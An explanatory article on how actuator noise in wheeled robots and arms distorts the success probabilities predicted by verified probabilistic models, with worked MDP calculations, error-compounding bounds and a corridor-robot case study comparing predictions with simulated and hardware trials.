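# Imprecise actuation and probabilistic decisions in autonomous robots: how action noise distorts the behaviour that a verified model predicts

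## How a robot's motion departs from its command, and what a verified model promises

An autonomous robot chooses its own actions and carries them out through actuators, such as motors, wheels, joints and grippers. Actuators are imprecise. A wheeled robot told to drive one metre may cover 97 centimetres and end up pointing slightly to the left, and a gripper that closes on a cup sometimes fails to grasp it. The commanded action is the instruction that the control software issues, and the executed action is what the robot's body then does. Actuation noise is the difference between the two, whether it varies at random or is the same every time.

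Before releasing a robot, engineers often analyse a mathematical model of the robot and its surroundings. They can prove that the model has a property (the robot never enters the stairwell) or compute a probability (it reaches the charging station in 96 per cent of runs), and the model is then called a verified model. Whether a result that holds for the model also holds for the real robot depends on how well the model represents actuation noise. It also depends on how the model represents the robot's choices, which the software may make at random or by a rule that the modeller did not specify.

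### One command, from software to floor

The software of a delivery robot with two powered wheels might issue the command "forward at 0.5 metres per second for one second". That command passes through several layers of hardware and firmware before the robot moves. In *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2026) review why behaviour that works in simulation fails on real machines, and they call the discrepancies that arise in these layers the "actuation gap". In their account, a mismatch here can dominate a robot's overall behaviour even when its perception and its model of the physics are perfect.

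A low-level controller first turns the requested speed into an electrical signal. It may filter the command to suppress vibration, limit how fast the signal can change, and cut it off at a maximum. Manufacturers usually restrict access to this layer, so a modeller often cannot find out exactly what it does. The power electronics then delay the signal by some hundreds of microseconds, round it to the nearest step they can produce, and enforce hard caps on current and voltage. A real motor lags behind the signal and has a dead zone near zero, where a small command produces no motion, but most simulators assume that it delivers torque instantly and in proportion to the signal. Gears add backlash, the slack between teeth that the motor must take up before the wheel follows. Available torque also scales with battery voltage, which drops under load and changes with temperature and age.

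The last link between command and motion is the contact between wheel and ground. Lecture slides from Maastricht University (2012) list common causes of error such as wheels of unequal diameter, bumps and carpet. Loose debris and patches of different friction also cause errors.

These causes produce different kinds of error, which a model has to treat differently. Random errors scatter the outcome around an average and partly cancel over a long series of moves, but a constant bias accumulates. If the left wheel is one per cent larger than the right and the wheels are half a metre apart, every metre of "straight" driving turns the robot by 0.01/0.5 = 0.02 radians, a little over one degree. After ten metres, the robot points 11 degrees off course and has drifted about a metre to the side.

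*Integrating Egocentric Localization for More Realistic Point-Goal Navigation Agents* (2020) gives a noise model for the LoCoBot, a small research robot, that includes both bias and random variation. The unwanted rotation during a forward move has a mean of 0.008 and a σ of 0.004. If σ is a standard deviation, as the symbol suggests, then over 50 forward moves the bias adds up to 0.40 while the random part grows only to about 0.004 × √50 = 0.028, so a model that included only the random part would miss nearly all of the error.

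Delay produces an error that depends on speed. A robot moving at 0.5 metres per second travels an extra five centimetres if its brake responds a tenth of a second late. Saturation occurs when an actuator reaches its maximum output. Larger commands then have no further effect, so the resulting error always leaves the robot too slow or too weak. A bell curve around the intended result describes outright failure badly, because a dropped cup is not a small deviation from a held cup. Modellers usually give failure a separate probability.

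### Measuring the error

For industrial arms there is a standard vocabulary. ISO's *Manipulating industrial robots* (1998), better known by its number, ISO 9283, sets out tests for accuracy, repeatability, overshoot, drift and several other characteristics. In the basic test the arm goes to the same commanded pose again and again while an external instrument records where it ends up. The recorded points form a cluster, whose average position is the barycentre. Positioning accuracy is the distance from the commanded position to the barycentre, which *Micrometer Positioning Accuracy With a Planar Parallel Continuum Robot* computes over at least 30 repetitions. Repeatability describes the width of the cluster. If l̄ is the average distance of the points from their barycentre and S is the standard deviation of those distances, then

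repeatability = l̄ + 3S.

Accuracy in this sense mostly measures bias, and repeatability measures random error. According to *A novel step-by-step procedure for the kinematic calibration of robots* (2025), the arms now in industrial use have very high repeatability but poor accuracy. The bias is harmless when a worker teaches the arm its positions by hand, because it is the same during teaching and replay, but it causes positioning errors when the positions come from a computer drawing, as in drilling or laser cutting.

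Tobuschat, Duenser and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Calibration Framework for High-Accuracy Articulated Robot Kinematics*, measured both quantities on a KUKA KR30, a factory arm with a reach of about two metres. Its repeatability was 14.5 micrometres, calculated from an average distance of 6.26 and a standard deviation of 2.75. Its average position error was 102.3 micrometres after a calibration that corrected only the lengths and angles of the links. Adding the bending of the joints under load to the model reduced the error to 69.9 micrometres. Adding thermal expansion then reduced it to 58.5, and adding errors in the gears reduced it to 26.8. About three quarters of the error that a purely geometric model would have to treat as noise was therefore predictable. The repeatability figure is slightly better than the arm's performance over the full 14-hour test, because the team first subtracted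 a slow drift that they attributed to room temperature. A model of the same arm working as the room temperature changes would have to include that drift.

Cheaper hardware is much less repeatable. The arm in *A low-cost and lightweight 6 DoF bimanual arm* (2025) had a repeatability of 2.63 millimetres in an ISO 9283 test, against about 0.1 millimetres for collaborative arms with high gear ratios. The ISO 9283 procedure transfers poorly to other kinds of robot. *Rethink Repeatable Measures of Robot Performance with Statistical Query* (2025) describes an attempt to adapt it to a humanoid robot, in which the test itself failed to give repeatable results.

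Mobile robots have no equivalent standard for positioning, and their errors are larger. In *A comparative study on the accuracy & repeatability of mobile robotic platforms*, Nabi Pour, Pierce and colleagues (2026) tracked five commercial machines with a laser instrument accurate to about six micrometres. The median error at standstill ranged from 8.2 millimetres for a KUKA KMP-1500 to 63.5 millimetres for Spot, Boston Dynamics' four-legged robot. The team could not calibrate the Clearpath Husky because, in its basic configuration, it estimates its position only by counting wheel turns, and the estimate drifted too far to match any fixed frame of reference.

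These figures compare a robot's reported position with its actual position, rather than its commanded motion with its actual motion. The two errors are related because a robot can correct for wheel slip only to the extent that it detects the slip, so error in its position estimate limits how accurately feedback can make the robot follow its commands.

### A formula for noisy motion

To put such errors into a model, roboticists often use the velocity motion model from *Probabilistic Robotics* (2005), the textbook by Sebastian Thrun, Wolfram Burgard and Dieter Fox. A command consists of a forward speed v and a turning speed ω. The model adds a random error to each and then moves the robot as though the disturbed values had been the command. In the notation of the study notes *Velocity Motion Model*, the errors have mean zero and these variances:

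- forward speed: α₁v² + α₂ω²
- turning speed: α₃v² + α₄ω²
- an extra rotation at the end of the move: α₅v² + α₆ω²

The six α parameters depend on the robot and the floor, and have to be fitted from data. The model adds an extra rotation because constant forward and turning speeds trace a circular arc. If the noise affected only those two speeds, the robot's final position would determine its final heading, which is not the case for real robots.

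The variance grows with the square of the speed, so the standard deviation grows in proportion to the speed. With α₁ = 0.01 and no turning, the standard deviation is 0.05 metres per second for a command of 0.5 metres per second, and 0.1 for a command of 1 metre per second. In this model, a robot commanded to stand still does not move. *Stochastic Motion Planning under Partial Observability for Mobile Robots* (2020) separates the input command from the executed command in the same way, with variances of the same form. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) instead leaves the commanded speeds unchanged and adds noise to the resulting position and heading. The Wolfram Demonstrations Project's *Probabilistic Models for Robot Motion* notes that wheel encoders often measure the motion more accurately than the command predicts it, and includes a second model based on encoder readings.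 Those readings are available only after the robot has moved, so a planner still needs the velocity model to predict the result of a command.

The model has two weaknesses that matter for verification. Its errors have mean zero, so it can't represent the effect of a larger left wheel unless someone adds a bias term. It also draws an independent error for every command, so the predicted noise depends on how the software divides up a motion. Suppose the robot drives at 1 metre per second for one second, with the standard deviation of 0.1 from above. If the software issues this motion as a single command, the distance covered has a standard deviation of 10 centimetres. If it issues ten commands of a tenth of a second each, the ten errors, each with a standard deviation of 1 centimetre, partly cancel, and the total standard deviation drops to 3.2 centimetres, even though the robot is the same.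 The α values are therefore meaningful only alongside the time step used to fit them. Aljalbout and colleagues make a related criticism of simulators in general, which tend to replace friction changes and debris with simple Gaussian noise and so lose the correlations of real disturbances in space and time.

### From noisy motion to a probability of success

Verification tools for such robots mostly use a coarser model of motion. Suppose the robot has to stop within 10 centimetres of a mark, and its stopping point is normally distributed around the mark with a standard deviation of 10 centimetres. It stops within the allowed range with probability 0.68, short of it with probability 0.16 and beyond it with probability 0.16. The modeller keeps only these three probabilities and discards the rest of the distribution.

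Such numbers are the transition probabilities of a Markov decision process (MDP). Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker (2022), in *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy*, define an MDP as a finite set of states with a starting state, a set of actions, and a rule that assigns to each state and available action a probability distribution over next states. Labels such as "goal" or "hazard" mark the states that matter. In their example, a robot moves on a grid of six squares. When it tries to move east from one square, it reaches the next square with probability 0.6 and stays where it was with probability 0.4.

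A policy, also called a strategy, is the rule by which the robot chooses its action. The choice may depend on the history, and it may be random with fixed probabilities. Once a policy determines how every choice is made, the remaining behaviour is purely probabilistic, and the MDP becomes a Markov chain.

Probabilistic model checking computes the probability that such a model satisfies a property. The engineer writes the property in temporal logic, a notation for statements about the order of events. For example, ¬hazard U goal means that the robot eventually reaches the goal and avoids danger until then, where ¬ means "not" and U means "until". In *Probabilistic Model Checking*, Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker (2025) survey 25 years of applications and name unreliable sensors and actuators among the reasons robotics needs such models. PRISM and Storm are widely used probabilistic model checkers.

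Three states are enough to show the calculation. A robot is en route, at the goal, or in danger, and it never leaves the goal or danger once it is there. En route it can drive fast or slowly:

| Action | Reaches goal | Still en route | In danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Slow | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.02 |

Let p be the probability that a robot which always drives fast eventually reaches the goal without passing through danger. On its next move it succeeds with probability 0.8, and with probability 0.1 it is back where it started, where its chance of success is still p. Therefore p = 0.8 + 0.1p, so p = 0.8/0.9 = 0.889. For a robot that always drives slowly, p = 0.5 + 0.48p, so p = 0.5/0.52 = 0.962.

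Real models have thousands or millions of states and one such equation for each, so the tools usually approximate the answer by starting from p = 0 and applying the equation repeatedly. For the fast robot this gives 0.8, 0.88, 0.888 and so on, which are the probabilities of success within one, two and three moves. With a limit of two moves, the fast robot succeeds with probability 0.88 and the slow one with probability 0.74. This deadline reverses the ranking of the two policies, so an engineer who leaves it out of the property will get the wrong recommendation.

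### Choices left open and choices made by chance

The table does not specify which action the robot takes. This is called a nondeterministic choice, and the analysis covers every way of making it. Whatever rule the software follows, whether it alternates, goes by the battery level or always drives fast, the probability of success lies between 0.889 and 0.962. An engineer verifying a guarantee uses the lower end, since the guarantee must hold under the worst policy, while one designing a controller looks for the policy that attains the upper end.

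A probabilistic choice has stated probabilities. If the robot tosses a fair coin before every move, its chances are the averages of the two rows: 0.65 for the goal, 0.29 for staying en route and 0.06 for danger. This gives a single probability of success, 0.65/0.71 = 0.915.

Not knowing how a program chooses is different from knowing that it chooses at random. Modelling an unknown rule as a coin toss gives a single probability, which is easier to report than a range. But the resulting 0.915 is not guaranteed if the software turns out to prefer the fast action, which succeeds with probability 0.889.

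Every figure so far also depends on the transition probabilities being exact, but these come from a fitted noise model, a batch of trials or a guess. Suppose slow driving really leads to danger with probability 0.04 and keeps the robot en route with probability 0.46. The chance of success becomes 0.5/0.54 = 0.926, so an error of 0.02 in the probability of danger changes the result by almost 0.036. One remedy is the interval MDP, in which each transition probability is known only to lie within a range.

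### Verifying decisions and verifying effects

Another approach is to leave the effects of the robot's actions out of the proof. *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2018) studies robots in which a separate program, the agent, makes high-level decisions from explicit beliefs and goals while a conventional control system moves the hardware. Dennis and colleagues check that the agent never believes that something bad is happening and never deliberately chooses an option that it believes to be unsafe, whereas the usual safety property is that nothing bad ever happens. Their tool runs the agent's actual code against every possible combination of incoming perceptions, so the result holds however the world behaves. Such guarantees are, in the paper's words, "about the autonomous system's decisions, not about its external effects".

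They stop there for two reasons. First, they think it is impossible to exhaustively verify a robot together with its environment, because the real world is continuous and unpredictable. Second, anyone who models the environment has to make assumptions about it, which end up in the model where users, and sometimes the modellers, cannot see them. A proof about decisions at least keeps those assumptions visible.

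This limitation is visible in one of their own examples, a simplified rescue robot that searches a grid for survivors. When the robot has found nobody on its square, its plan for moving on records that the square is empty, records the belief that the robot is on the next square, and then issues the command to move. If the wheels spun in the rubble, the robot would believe that it was on a square it had never reached. Unless a later perception corrected this belief, the robot could mark that square as empty too. Every property about what the agent concludes from its beliefs would still hold, even with this false belief.

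Dennis and colleagues expect a separate analysis of the control system to supply theorems about what the actions achieve, which one can then combine with the proof about the agent. For a robot with noisy actuators, though, most of the difficulty lies in that separate analysis. The proof about the agent's decisions is still useful, particularly for checking whether the software would choose as a competent human operator would, but it doesn't establish how often the robot arrives.

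### How small errors compound

A small error in a model's transition probabilities can grow into a large one over a whole task. Suppose the task takes 20 steps and every one must succeed. If each step succeeds with probability 0.99, the task succeeds with probability 0.99²⁰ = 0.818. If the true figure is 0.97, the task succeeds with probability 0.97²⁰ = 0.544. An error of 0.02 per step, which a few dozen trials would not reveal, changes the task's probability of success by 0.274.

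A general bound covers cases in which the steps are less uniform. It applies to two models that have the same states and starting state and follow the same policy. In every state, their distributions over the next state must differ by at most e in total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any one event. The bound limits how much the two models can differ in the probability of an event determined by the first n steps.

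The proof is by coupling, which means running both models side by side and letting them share their random draws as far as possible. The overlap of the two distributions is the sum, over all possible next states, of the smaller of the two probabilities that the models give each state. It equals one minus the total variation distance, so it is at least 1 − e. With probability equal to the overlap, both models move to the same state, drawn from the overlapping part. Otherwise, each model moves to a state drawn from what is left of its own distribution. Each model, looked at alone, still moves with exactly its own probabilities.

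After one step the two models are in the same state with probability at least 1 − e. If they are together, they stay together for another step with probability at least 1 − e. They are therefore together for all n steps with probability at least (1 − e)ⁿ. An event can come out differently in the two models only if they have separated, so the two probabilities of the event differ by at most

1 − (1 − e)ⁿ.

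With e = 0.02 and n = 20, this is 0.332. Adding a possible separation of e at every step gives a cruder figure, ne = 0.4.

Both bounds are in the literature. Bian and Abate (2017), in *On the Relationship between Bisimulation and Trace Equivalence*, prove the bound 1 − (1 − e)ⁿ for whole runs of a Markov chain, note that it is at most ne, and extend it to every temporal-logic property with a fixed time limit. Their condition is looser than the one used here because it also allows states to be matched when they are similar but not identical. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, use the overlap argument to reach the same expression for the distribution over states at a given step. They measure distance as the sum of absolute differences, which is twice the total variation, so their formula has e/2 where the one above has e. They also derive the linear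 bound and show that it keeps adding error at every step, even after the two models' distributions have stopped overlapping and can move no further apart.

The difference hardly matters for short tasks and matters a great deal for long ones:

| Steps | Success at 0.99 | Success at 0.97 | Actual difference | 1 − (1 − e)ⁿ | ne |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.951 | 0.859 | 0.092 | 0.096 | 0.10 |
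| 20 | 0.818 | 0.544 | 0.274 | 0.332 | 0.40 |
| 50 | 0.605 | 0.218 | 0.387 | 0.636 | 1.00 |
| 100 | 0.366 | 0.048 | 0.318 | 0.867 | 2.00 |

At 50 steps the linear bound has reached 1, so it rules out no possible difference. The coupling bound is also well above the actual difference by then, but no general formula can improve on it, because Lobel and Parr give a pair of models that attains it. In one model the process stays in a good state forever, and in the other it leaves that state permanently with probability e at each step. With e = 0.02, the probabilities of still being in the good state after 20 steps are 1 and 0.668, and the difference of 0.332 equals the coupling bound. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes that progress has to come from training better simulators, since a sharper analysis of the same error can add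 little.

Solving the formula for e shows how precise the measurements must be. To keep two models within 0.05 of each other over 20 steps, e can be no more than about 0.0026. If an action fails about three times in a hundred, estimating its failure rate that precisely takes roughly 18,000 trials, and in principle that many for each state in which the robot uses the action.

Total variation can also exaggerate small errors in motion. If a model predicts that the robot stops at exactly 1.000 metres and the robot always stops at 1.001, the two distributions don't overlap, so e = 1, although the error is a millimetre. The bound is useful only if the modeller divides the world into regions coarse enough that a millimetre rarely changes which region the robot is in. Simulation gap functions avoid the problem by measuring the error as a distance.

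### Three tries at a locked door

The compounding calculation used the same success rate for all 20 steps. This is valid only if each step has the same chance of success regardless of what happened before, which is often not true of robots.

A robot has to push open a door, and its records show that a first push fails three times in ten. The designer allows three tries and models each as an independent event with a 0.3 chance of failure. In this model, all three fail with probability 0.3³ = 0.027, so the robot gets through more than 97% of the time. But if pushes fail because three doors in ten are locked, every push at a locked door fails, and the probability that all three fail is 0.3. The model then underestimates the chance of failure by a factor of about eleven. No record of first pushes, however long, can reveal this error, because both explanations predict the same 0.3 failure rate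 for the first push.

Mixed cases are probably more common. If one door in ten is locked and each push on the others fails independently with probability 2/9, the first push still fails with probability 0.3, and all three pushes fail with probability 0.11.

The coupling bound does not help the designer here. It requires the two models to differ by at most e at every step, given everything that has already happened. The models agree on the first push. After one failure, the model with independent tries gives the next push a 0.3 chance of failing, while at the locked door that chance is 1, so the models differ by 0.7. An engineer who estimated e only from first pushes would have set it to zero.

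Assuming that failures are independent can also make a prediction too pessimistic. In the earlier task, 20 steps must all succeed, each with a success rate of 0.99. If the failures all come from one run in a hundred in which a wheel is jammed from the start, the task succeeds with probability 0.99, rather than the 0.818 that independence gives. Correlated failures are concentrated in fewer runs, which helps a robot that needs an unbroken run of successes but hurts one that relies on trying again. The harmful case deserves more attention because retrying is the standard remedy for a weak gripper or a slipping wheel.

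Many causes of actuation noise persist, as a lock does. A worn wheel is still worn on the next move, a low battery stays low until someone charges it, and carpet continues for the length of the corridor. The theory can handle this by making the persistent cause part of the state, so that "at a locked door" and "at an unlocked door" become different states with different transition probabilities. This makes the calculation correct again, but it also makes the model larger, and because the robot cannot see the lock, it has to infer which state it is in from its own failures. Engineers also need to know how often a second push succeeds after the first has failed, which they cannot learn from a log that records only the overall failure rate.

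## A corridor robot whose predicted success rate was checked on hardware

In *Temporal Logic Motion Planning and Control With Probabilistic Satisfaction Guarantees*, Lahijanian, Andersson and Belta (2012) modelled a small wheeled robot using states that record part of its history, much as the locked-door example requires. They computed the robot's chance of completing two tasks, then ran both tasks on the robot.

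The robot was an iRobot Create, which is based on the Roomba vacuum cleaner, with a laptop, a laser range finder and a reader for RFID tags (small radio labels) on top. It drove through a maze of nine corridors and five intersections with movable foam walls. A line of tags marked every boundary between a corridor and an intersection, which let the software track which region the robot was in. Lahijanian and colleagues assume that this information is never wrong, so the only uncertainty in their model is where the robot goes next.

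### Four commands and how they fail

The robot had four motion commands: FollowRoad for corridors, and GoLeft, GoRight and GoStraight for intersections. Each command ran a feedback controller that read the laser at two angles relative to the robot's heading and steered towards the midpoint between the two points the laser hit. The two angles depended on the command. The robot turned faster the further its heading was from the midpoint, and its forward speed dropped as it got closer to an obstacle. Every controller also included obstacle avoidance and emergency actions.

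Feedback corrects much of the error caused by actuation noise. If a wheel slips, the next laser reading shows the heading error and the controller turns the robot back. The remaining failures are less frequent but larger, because the robot leaves an intersection by the wrong exit. In one simulated run, GoRight failed because the laser readings did not show the corridor on the right. The controller measures its two angles from the robot's heading, so a robot that enters an intersection a few degrees off can aim them at the wrong stretch of wall and end up in a different corridor.

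The model records only which region the robot enters next, so a single transition probability combines the effects of wheel slip, laser noise, delays, the controller's design and the shape of the intersection. The modeller doesn't have to describe each cause separately, but the probabilities apply only to one robot in one maze. New tyres or a wider corridor would require new trials.

### Why each state is a pair of regions

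Lahijanian and colleagues made each state an ordered pair, the previous region followed by the current one. They needed both regions because the result of a command also depends on the robot's heading, and its heading in an intersection depends on the corridor it came from. In state C1–I2, the robot has entered intersection 2 from corridor 1. GoLeft should take it to I2–C4, GoRight to I2–C3 and GoStraight to I2–C6.

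The layout has two four-way and three three-way intersections, which have 2 × 4 + 3 × 3 = 17 openings onto corridors. The robot can cross each opening in two directions, which gives 34 states. In the 17 states where the robot is in a corridor, only FollowRoad is available. Of the 17 states where it is in an intersection, eight allow three commands and nine allow two. The model therefore needs 17 + 24 + 18 = 59 probability distributions, one for each command available in each state.

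Lahijanian, Wasniewski and colleagues report in *Motion Planning and Control from Temporal Logic Specifications with Probabilistic Satisfaction Guarantees*, a 2010 conference paper on the same experiment, that the team chose pairs after extensive trials with the robot. A pair still only approximates the heading, so the model treats two robots in state C1–I2 as identical even if they point in slightly different directions.

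### Failure rates from repeated trials

Measuring 59 distributions on the robot would have taken too long, so the team used a simulator that reproduced the response times, sensing and control errors, and laser noise they had measured on the robot. They ran 500 trials for each command in each state, or 29,500 in total. At one minute per trial, the real robot would have needed almost three weeks of continuous driving.

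In each trial, the simulated robot started at the beginning of the first region of the pair and drove into the second. It then carried out the command under test, and the simulator recorded which region it reached. The share of the 500 trials that ended in each region became the transition probability. For a command with a 90 per cent success rate, 500 trials give a standard error of 0.013, or a 95 per cent confidence interval of about ±0.026. Lahijanian and colleagues entered the estimates as exact numbers, whereas an interval MDP would have kept the range around each one.

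An algorithm uses these probabilities to compute the policy with the highest chance of success. When two actions are nearly tied, estimation error can change which one it picks. In the team's four-state teaching example, one action succeeds with probability 0.56 and otherwise fails. Another succeeds with probability 0.5, fails with probability 0.4 and otherwise leaves the robot where it was, so a robot that keeps using it succeeds with probability 0.5/0.9 = 0.556. The algorithm picks the first action by a margin of 0.004. If the 0.56 had come from 500 trials, its standard error would be 0.022, far too large to rank the two actions. Picking the wrong one would barely lower the robot's chance of success. But an algorithm that always takes the highest estimate will favour actions whose success rates were overestimated by chance, so the overall success rate it computes tends to be too high.

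The trials take most of the time. For a larger maze with 52 states they took about eight hours, and computing a policy then took less than 0.06 seconds. Once the probabilities are known, an engineer can therefore analyse a new task quickly. Hoffmann, Ireland and colleagues (2016), in *Autonomous Agent Behaviour Modelled in PRISM*, divide the work in the same way for a drone that searches an arena for objects and carries them to a deposit site. They simulated individual actions, entered the results into a model with 116 million states, and could check a property in 5 to 14 minutes. Simulating 10,000 complete missions took more than two weeks. They calculated a probability of mission success between 0.679 and 0.761, a range that arises because they rounded the simulated durations both up and down and left the choice between the two open. They did not fly a real drone, and they leave a proof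 that links the simulation to the model for future work.

Even simulation becomes too slow when the environment is large enough. In *Temporal Logic Motion Control using Actor-Critic Methods*, Ding, Wang and colleagues (2012) write that it is usually infeasible to obtain a probability for every action in every state of such an environment. Their method instead uses sample runs of the robot to improve a randomised policy, and computes transition probabilities only when it needs them.

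### Predicted, simulated and measured success

Each region of the maze was labelled safe (S), relatively safe (R) or unsafe, and some were also labelled as having a medical supply (M) or being the destination (D). In the stricter of the two tasks, the robot had to reach the destination through regions that were either safe or relatively safe with a medical supply. In temporal logic this is (S ∨ (R ∧ M)) U D, where ∨ means "or", ∧ means "and" and U means "until". The lenient task allowed all safe and relatively safe regions. Any run that completes the strict task also completes the lenient one, so the best possible success rate is at least as high for the lenient task.

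Lahijanian and colleagues computed the best policy for each task, then ran it 500 times in the simulator and 35 times on the robot:

| Task | Predicted by the model | Simulator, 500 runs | Robot, 35 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 0.227 | 0.260 | 0.229 |
| Lenient | 0.674 | 0.642 | 0.629 |

The hardware rates correspond to 8 and 22 successes. In one successful run of the lenient task, the robot passed through four intersections. If that route were the only way to succeed, a rate of 0.674 would mean the robot took the correct exit at each intersection about 91 per cent of the time.

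The table contains two checks. The simulator also supplied the model's transition probabilities, so comparing the prediction with the 500 simulated runs tests whether pairs of regions capture enough of the robot's history. Comparing the simulated runs with the robot tests whether the simulator resembles the real machine. In the strict task, the prediction (0.227) was 0.033 below the simulated rate and the robot's rate (0.229) was 0.031 below it, so they nearly match only because the two gaps almost cancel. In the lenient task, the prediction was above the simulated rate and the robot's rate was below it, so the gaps add up to 0.045.

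The match was also partly luck. If the robot's true success rate in the strict task were exactly 0.227, 35 runs would still produce eight successes, the closest possible result, only about one time in six.

### How much 35 runs can show

The robot succeeded in 8 of 35 runs of the strict task, which gives a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 0.12 to 0.39. Its true success rate could be as low as just over half the predicted rate or as high as 1.7 times the predicted rate. For the lenient task, the interval runs from 0.46 to 0.77, and narrowing it to 0.05 either side of the estimate would take about 360 runs.

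Lahijanian and colleagues compared the robot with the simulator using the chi-square test and Fisher's exact test, which calculate how surprising an observed difference would be if the two underlying rates were equal. They found no significant difference and concluded that the results were "statistically from the same distributions with 95% confidence". That conclusion doesn't follow, because testing at the 5 per cent level only limits false alarms. If the rates are equal, the test finds a significant difference at most one time in twenty. Finding no significant difference doesn't give the same assurance that the rates are equal, and tests on small samples can miss large differences. If the robot's true success rate in the lenient task were 0.50, against the simulated 0.64, a comparison of this size would still find no significant difference about six times in ten.

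To show that two rates match, an experimenter must first choose the largest tolerable difference, say 0.1, and then collect enough data to rule out anything larger. Thirty-five runs are too few for that, since both intervals extend more than 0.1 on either side of the measured rate.

The team also checked the transition probabilities directly. They picked four of the 59 distributions at random, measured them on the robot, and again found no significant difference from the simulator. Random selection prevented them from choosing the easy cases, but four is a small sample. If six of the 59 were badly wrong, a random draw of four would miss all six with probability 0.64. Each comparison also had the weakness just described, and some used only a few hardware trials.

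The hardware runs do rule out large errors in the predictions. They make a true success rate below 0.46 in the lenient task unlikely, and they confirm that the strict task is much harder. The model predicted a difference of 0.45 between the two success rates, and the measured difference was 0.40. All of this evidence comes from 70 runs in one maze. The 2012 article repeats the hardware results from the 2010 conference paper, and its complex tasks ran only in the simulator.

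### Explaining the remaining gap

Lahijanian and colleagues attribute the small discrepancies between prediction and simulation to remaining "non-Markovian behavior", meaning effects of the robot's history that the pairs of regions do not capture. Plausibly, a robot that leaves a turn at a bad angle and enters a short corridor may reach the next intersection before FollowRoad has straightened it. It would then be less likely than usual to turn correctly, although its pair of regions is the same.

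The team's trial procedure could add to this effect. Every trial began at the start of the first region, without any earlier driving. When that region was an intersection, the team used the command most likely to take the robot into the second region. During a task, the robot sometimes enters a corridor because a different command failed, and its heading is then probably less typical.

For the two tasks they tried on hardware, however, chance alone is enough to explain the difference between the predicted and simulated success rates. The 95 per cent interval around the simulated 0.260 runs from 0.22 to 0.30 and includes the predicted 0.227. The interval around the simulated 0.642 runs from 0.60 to 0.68 and includes the predicted 0.674. The predictions also have sampling error because they rest on 500 trials per command. For a route with four turns, that error alone has a standard deviation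 of about 0.02.

The larger maze gives slightly more support to the team's explanation. It had 13 corridors and eight intersections, and the tasks were more complicated. One required the robot to avoid both unsafe regions and any region from which it was likely to enter a relatively safe one.

| Task in the larger maze | Predicted | Simulator, 500 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Reach destination, avoiding risky regions | 0.152 | 0.118 |
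| Reach first of two destinations | 0.456 | 0.435 |
| Reach both destinations in order | 0.259 | 0.244 |
| Average cost of commands, third task | 5.43 | 5.27 |

The interval around 0.118 runs from 0.09 to just under 0.15, so the prediction of 0.152 falls just outside it. One marginal miss among five success rates, counting both mazes, is weak evidence of a real effect. Four of the five predictions are higher than the simulated rates, but an algorithm that favours estimates that are high by chance would also produce this pattern. One could easily test for the effect directly by sorting the simulated runs by the region before last and checking whether the same command in the same state succeeds more often after some histories than after others.

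### Lower bounds and later trials

*Temporal Logic Motion Planning* predicts a success rate, whereas *Control of Noisy Differential-Drive Vehicles from Time-Bounded Temporal Logic Specifications* (2012) proves that, if its assumptions about noise hold, the vehicle completes its task with at least the probability computed for the MDP. This lower bound still holds if the vehicle succeeds more often than computed, but it may be far too low to be useful. The 2012 paper reports a discrepancy between the probabilities from the MDP and those from simulation, and names a less conservative model of the uncertainty as future work.

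In *Performance Verification for Robot Missions in Uncertain Environments*, Lyons, Arkin and colleagues later made a larger comparison with hardware. They ran 100 physical trials in which two robots had to reach their goals in a laboratory with one to three obstacles, whose number and positions changed between runs. The team produced the predictions and the trial results independently and compared them only at the end, so nobody could adjust the model to fit the results.

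Lyons and colleagues compared the predicted and measured probabilities that both robots stop within a given distance of their goals, over a range of distances. Where their tool predicted certain failure or certain success, the trials agreed to within about 0.01. For distances between roughly 0.5 and 2 metres, the predicted probability was between 0 and 1, and most of the discrepancies occurred there, some of them large. They advise mission designers to avoid this middle range, for instance by changing the speed limits or using different robots.

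Predictions and trials agree more easily when the predicted probability is near 0 or 1. Any model that gets the rough size of the position error right will predict success when the tolerance is generous. Checking a prediction of certain success also takes many trials, since even 100 successes out of 100 are compatible with a failure rate of 3 per cent. At the edge of the region where the tool had predicted success with probability 1, the success rate in trials was 0.99, which is close enough for most purposes, though a single failure refutes a literal guarantee. The corridor robot's predictions, 0.227 and 0.674, both lie in the middle range, where model errors show up most clearly but 35 runs leave the widest confidence intervals.

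### Adding errors to a controller built for perfect hardware

Lahijanian and colleagues estimated the failure rates first and then computed a policy to suit them. Benjamin Johnson and Hadas Kress-Gazit instead start with a controller generated automatically from a task written in temporal logic. Such a controller is proven to fulfil the task if the robot's sensors and actuators are perfect. They then examine how often the same controller succeeds when the sensors and actuators make errors.

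*Probabilistic Analysis of Correctness of High-Level Robot Behavior with Sensor Error* (Johnson and Kress-Gazit, 2011) deals with faulty sensors. For small examples, its method can give the success probability as a formula in the error rates, so a designer can see which error matters most. For larger examples, it gives numbers. *Analyzing and revising high-level robot behaviors under actuator error* (Johnson and Kress-Gazit, 2013) extends the analysis to actuators. The controller is combined with probabilistic models of the environment's behaviour and of the actuation error, and a probabilistic model checker computes how likely the combined model is to meet the specification. *Analyzing and revising synthesized controllers for robots with sensing and actuation errors* (Johnson and Kress-Gazit, 2015) covers both kinds of error. Its method also generates suggestions for the designer, who can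 revise either the task specification or the low-level components.

A single failed action can leave a controller of this kind with no instruction to follow, because the controller may not cover outcomes that perfect hardware could never produce. Suppose a patrol robot makes four right turns per lap and each turn succeeds with probability 0.9. When a turn fails, the robot goes straight on into a corridor where the controller has no command for it. In the probabilistic model, this outcome is a dead end, a state that the robot never leaves. The robot therefore completes one lap with probability 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.656 and ten laps with probability 0.9⁴⁰ ≈ 0.015.

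Patrol tasks often require the robot to keep visiting the same places forever. If the model has a dead end, the probability of fulfilling such a task is zero, whether each turn succeeds with probability 0.9 or 0.999. This result is correct and doesn't contradict the proof, which assumes perfect hardware. To get a useful number, a designer has to compute the probability of completing a fixed number of laps.

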